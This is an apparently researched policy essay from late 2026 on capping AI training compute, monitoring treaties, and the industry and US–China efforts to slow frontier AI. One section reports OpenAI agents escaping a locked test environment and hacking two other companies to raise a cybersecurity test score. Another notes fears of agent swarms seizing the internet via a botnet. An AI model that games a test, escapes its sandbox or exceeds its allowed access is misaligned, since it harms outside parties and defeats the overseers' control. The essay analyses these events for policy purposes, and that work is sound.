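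Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit the code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Owners of more than 16 connected H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to register them and move any that weren't already in a declared facility to one. Owners could keep using the chips remotely, for example to run existing models.

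The number 16 follows from the other limits. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A group just under the limit could therefore secretly do a run that should be reported, but a banned run would take impractically long.

The search for existing chips has to be very thorough. The world had very roughly 17 million H100s' worth of AI chips at the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1% of these and one owner held all the missed chips, that owner could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. The missed chips would probably be scattered, though, and gathering them unnoticed would be hard.

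### How fast a fixed cap wears out

Suppose methods improve by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at a fixed cap *C* gives the performance that once took

$$C\,g^{\,t}$$

so a cap that is meant to keep capability constant has to fall to

$$\frac{C}{g^{\,t}}$$

The table uses a threefold yearly improvement, which is also the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

| Years after the cap begins | Compute a 10^24 FLOP run would once have needed | Cap that keeps capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that cap |
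|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day |

After three years, a legal training run could produce a model as capable as one trained with GPT-4's compute when the cap began. After six years, it could match one trained with Grok 4's compute at that time. Regulators could prevent this by cutting the cap to a third of its level each year, but in a little over four years the cap would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which nobody has to report anything.

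By then, regulators would be trying to police ordinary computers. A high-end gaming card from 2025 has about a fifth of an H100's speed. In the sixth year, one such card could reach the lowered cap in under three months, provided the model fit in its memory. Hardware is also getting cheaper, and if price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, 16 H100s' worth of chips would cost about $46,000 after six years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Aguirre concedes that the caps will become harder to maintain and may lose relevance.

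The length of the delay depends heavily on *g*. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the equivalent of Grok 4's run after 2.7 years if methods improve tenfold a year, after 5.7 years at threefold and after 15 years at 1.5-fold. The cap's level matters less than one might expect, since making it ten times lower adds only 2.1 years at threefold a year.

A cap might slow the algorithmic improvements that would weaken it. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the best-known improvements help mostly at large scale, so they would be less useful to people limited to small runs. Developers would also have no new frontier models to copy from and less revenue to spend on research. But a sudden breakthrough could use up several years of margin at once, leaving no time to adjust the cap.

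The voting rules in the draft agreement make this harder. Its technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction while algorithms continue to improve. If the cap instead fell threefold each year unless both governments agreed to stop it, a veto by either would keep the cap falling, which is the safer outcome.

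### Limits on research and chip production

If a ban on research cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, it would take 34 years instead of 5.7 for the 10^24 cap to allow the equivalent of Grok 4's training run. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Their draft would restrict research on better training methods for general AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specific applications would remain legal.

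They think enforcement is feasible because few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory guessed in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. Under their proposal, governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organizations, protect whistleblowers and pay former AI developers to do safer work.

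This would probably expose large secret projects. According to the draft itself, it might miss a few people trying out a new idea on ordinary hardware, and a few people are sometimes enough to find a better algorithm. The ban would probably slow progress a great deal without stopping it.

The draft is also out of date in one important way. Its approach to monitoring relies on a judgment from August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem to contribute much to building superintelligence. By November 2026, OpenAI reported that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors have to check what people ask the models to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that it would require much more invasive controls.

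Chip factories would stay open, but inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data center, and the council could limit yearly production. The limit is meant to prevent breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and races ahead before anyone can stop it. Colossus 2 has enough raw speed to perform 10^24 operations in about 25 minutes. If the world destroyed its AI chips and closed the factories, a breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reject that option because it would give up the benefits of existing AI, so their plan relies on other governments reacting within days or weeks.

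### States that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both halted but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

MIRI proposes keeping chips and chipmaking machines away from countries that refuse to join. Their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. A holdout with 10,000 H100s would need about 2.7 years to repeat Grok 4's run with today's methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a holdout that started two years later with the same chips would need less than four months. Denying chips therefore works much better if the research ban works too.

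Countries that joined would get access to supervised compute, technical help and a share of the benefits. Those outside would face trade restrictions and bans on their AI services. Citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, even after moving abroad. If a country still appeared to be building superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or bombing the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters.

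MIRI acknowledges that a handful of emigrating researchers could greatly help a holdout, that small countries may not want to pay for monitoring, and that companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside. It also compares the plan with nuclear non-proliferation, a mixed precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, while the draft's premise is that a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

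The threat of force is credible against a small country but much less so against a nuclear power, so the plan depends on both China and the United States wanting it.

### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger because further training can make an existing model much more capable, as it did with OpenAI's o1. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to address this. It would probably have stopped DeepSeek from turning V3 into its reasoning model R1, since R1's total compute exceeded V3's by several times that limit. But the limit doesn't cover better prompts or giving a model more computing time to answer, and nobody can withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

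Developers can also build a capable model under the draft's cap by training it on text that larger models have written. Microsoft's Phi-4 matched GPT-4 with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, partly because Microsoft trained it this way. Aguirre's accounting would include the larger models' compute in the new model's total. Scher and colleagues would instead inspect the training data of any run that size.

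Developers can also spread training over many sites, so that no single site looks large. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and bans research that would make spreading easier. Using more sites also means involving more people who might reveal the project. This is probably enough to stop an ordinary company, but a determined government with its own secret facilities would be harder to stop.

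### Who controls the monitors?

Enforcing a cap would require knowing who owned large clusters, what they ran on them and what AI researchers were working on. That information would also be useful to a government that wanted to control its citizens. Aguirre acknowledges that within a country such a system looks a lot like nationalizing computation, although he thinks it is safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI.

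Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is persuasive if someone is likely to build an obedient superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting a definite increase in surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The surveillance would also grow over time, because as the cap falls, monitors have to watch smaller clusters and more people.

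### Buying time for defenses

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, centered her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this growing burden. She argued that once a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability, the cost of copying it falls so quickly that keeping it from everyone else would take increasingly intrusive controls. She proposed using the time before the capability spreads, which she called an adaptation buffer, to prepare. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers before AI that helps design viruses became widely available.

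Pilz, Heim and Brown had reached a similar conclusion from their model of falling costs. The largest developers usually discover a capability first, so they can warn governments about it, and governments can build defenses while the capability is still expensive. Limits on chips then have to keep the number of capable parties small only for long enough for governments to prepare.

How long the buffer lasts depends a lot on whether developers publish their weights. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones within four to eight months, which is long enough to fix many software flaws but much too short to build vaccine factories. If developers near the frontier kept their weights secret and secure, a company with a twentieth of the leader's budget would need about two years to catch up by itself, and limits on how many chips it could buy would make it take longer.

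Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation can be enough. They expect some technologies, probably including biological weapons, to favor attackers permanently, and others to favor them for a dangerous period before defenses are ready. Toner's proposal is meant for misuse, where people can often work out in advance what to protect. Screening DNA orders would do little against an AI that nobody can control. Delay helps with that danger only if researchers use the time to learn how to control such a system, or if governments use it to agree on a longer halt.

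## Who would have to agree today, and what has been tried?

No country has capped the compute that developers may use for training, so attempts at restraint have relied mostly on persuasion. In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading laboratory announced a pause.

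A year passed before any other organization matched GPT-4, so the pause needed the consent of only OpenAI and perhaps two or three companies close behind it. The number of parties can't have been the problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause at that time "made little sense". The models of 2023 were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a serious way, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He isn't a neutral judge, because he runs one of the companies that the letter's signatories wanted to pause. But if he is right, developers had little reason to agree to a pause in 2023, even though fewer of them had to agree then than at any time since.

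### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI didn't need anyone else's consent to pause. The pause can't have lasted very long, since the company had a much stronger model by November.

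A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

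Only the US government had to agree to this, and no company had to slow down. In its statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

### Rivals who agreed in principle

By September, Amodei had come to think the need was already present. He wrote that AI had been speeding up work on its own successors since roughly the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training, and proposed a three-step plan.

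| Step | Whose consent it needs | Who had given it by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access | that company's | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress | the companies' and, for some measures, their governments' | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, in principle |
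| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | above all that of the United States and China | neither, beyond talks |

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's plan soon after he published it. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the incident that alarmed Amodei, because OpenAI's agents did their hacking during an internal test.

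President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His consent mattered because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Several of the most important developers were willing to talk about limits, but a single government stood in the way. Some members of Congress wanted to go further than Amodei. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

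### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the document that Altman calls the White House Accords. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The executives came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

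- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The four layers don't limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own.

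Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Even so, the signatories include five of the six American companies best placed to build a frontier system. A group of that size can evidently agree quickly on something that requires little of its members. The signatures may not mean much for long, though. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned by late November.

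The most useful part may be a promise to meet regularly and set common safety standards. Altman used that promise in November to bring up actual limits.

### A limit on log-perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and on what they would have to achieve before crossing it. One possible condition was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Every developer near the limit would have to agree, including any that had never published its losses.

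A fixed limit on loss, unlike a fixed cap on training compute, doesn't loosen as methods improve. But it is harder to enforce, because an inspector can spot a very large data center from outside, while measuring a model's loss requires access to the model.

OpenAI concedes that losses are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from reasoning. Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It can't be zero, because text is never completely predictable, and as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in ability. Suppose a developer's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is *L*, the share of the avoidable error that has gone is

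$$\frac{0.76-0.70}{0.76-L}$$

That is 23% if the floor is 0.50 and 55% if it is 0.65. The developers would therefore have to choose a limit of 0.70 without knowing whether it was cautious or reckless.

Microsoft published its own score and promised to keep reporting its progress on a common test set. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than Pachocki's post. The Next Web reported that they wanted developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

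Anthropic answered on 4 December. Mowshowitz had worried that securities law might keep it from publishing its models' losses until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. Kaplan published them anyway and offered to work with other developers. But he argued that log-perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expected a limit to push companies toward doing this.

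The jump from GPT-4o to o1 showed that his objection is strong. A limit that also used capability tests would be harder to get around, but developers would have to agree on the tests and keep replacing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to slow down, but after this exchange they still had no agreed way to measure their pace.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for Congress. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outpaced its safeguards. The most specific rule is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help build the next one.

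With a law, far fewer parties would have to agree. Congress and the president could bind every American developer at once, including those that never signed anything. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks voluntary promises aren't enough, because a single company that backs out could put the public at risk. He concludes that restraint has to be compulsory, whereas Yudkowsky, who also assumes that one defector is enough, concludes that it can't hold.

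Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. Competition probably explains much of the difference. In the essay, Amodei describes American laboratories as rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could lose most of its lead. If all American companies waited 90 days twice in a year, they could lose up to six months to China. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers and older models could keep working during the wait.

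Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending Chinese remote access to foreign data centers, and acting against distillation. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. That description doesn't fit the wait well, since the leaders would lose the most from it. It fits the measures against distillation better, because they would slow down anyone trying to catch up with Anthropic. Any policy that keeps the number of capable parties small also protects the companies that are already capable, so people will probably suspect every such proposal of regulatory capture, whatever the motives behind it.

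Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's broader strategy of leading the industry by example. A company that stays in the lead to spread good safety practices also gives its rivals a reason to speed up.

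The developers' behavior has been mixed. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Yet it told investors in its stock market prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Google, whose AI chief had backed the September plan, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

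### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, a few days after other world leaders made a proposal for AI controls that neither the United States nor China joined, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). The two presidents set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said that people must always keep the development of AI under control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

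US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails" and worried that the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone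 would negotiate them. Still, this was a notable change for Trump, who had spent the autumn arguing that regulation would help China win.

The clearest result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict what either country builds. Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

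Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Amodei wants such restrictions alongside a safety agreement. To Beijing, that combination looks like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his September plan as a way to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. A promise to relax the controls in exchange for inspections might address this objection, but the United States would give up part of its lead before it knew whether the inspections worked.

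### Who is outside

Of the 11 teams that could probably match the best public models within a year, five belong to companies that signed the White House Accord. A sixth belongs to Microsoft, which has published a loss score but hasn't signed. The other five are Chinese, and American law can't make them wait 90 days.

Publishers of open weights pose a separate problem, because nobody can impose a waiting period on people who have already downloaded a model. American companies disagree about what to do. Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open-weight models in the summer, then said it had never asked for a ban on them but did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. OpenAI wants the open-source community to help develop the tools for pacing.

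Newer laboratories are only partly involved. Employees of Thinking Machines and of Inherent Laboratories, a London company, signed the July letter, but neither company signed the accord. In August, the White House discussed the rules for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules were secret.

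Governments' own projects have received the least attention. The accord and Amodei's proposed law apply to companies, so restraining a military that trained its own frontier model would require a separate agreement. Few governments seem to be training such models now, but a limit that stopped private developers would give governments a reason to start.

### Too many parties, or too little trust?

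Optimists can argue that the leaders should agree now, while they are still few enough to do so. Three rivals soon backed Amodei, and six American companies are few enough for one regulator to watch. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Chinese developers might then slow down too, to the extent that they learn from American models.

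A pessimist would reply that if even a handful of parties can't agree, their number isn't the main problem. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, which needs only two players. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

The record up to December 2026 fits the pessimistic view better. In 2023, when only one company had a model as good as GPT-4, the heads of the leading laboratories ignored a request for a six-month pause. By late 2026 about 11 teams were near the frontier, and several of those laboratory heads were asking for limits. Support for limits grew as the number of teams rose, when it should have fallen if numbers mattered most. It grew because the danger had become easier to see, above all after the attack on Hugging Face. When American leaders explain why they can't stop, they usually cite one rival,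 China, and rarely mention the dozens of companies that might follow.

As of 5 December, it is too early to say that the latest proposals, made on 30 November, have failed. The two presidents expect to meet again in Florida later in the month. But talking about limits is much easier than accepting them, so the growth in support since 2023 may overstate how much has changed.

The two views lead to different expectations for 2027.

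| | If the number of parties is the main obstacle | If competition and distrust are |
|---|---|---|
| A binding limit among American leaders | possible in 2027, and less likely each year after that | unlikely without a law or trusted inspectors, even between two companies |
| If a limit is agreed and then fails | an outsider passes it first | a member breaks it or leaves |
| A new company reaches the frontier | support for limits drops noticeably | little changes |
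| Evaluators show that they can catch violations | a modest help, since outsiders remain | a large help |
| Another serious AI incident | brief alarm, then the same difficulty | possibly enough for an agreement |

An early test will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to start the pretraining run it postponed. It has promised to wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. If OpenAI and Google have used the delay to pull ahead, Anthropic will find a second postponement much harder to justify to its new shareholders.
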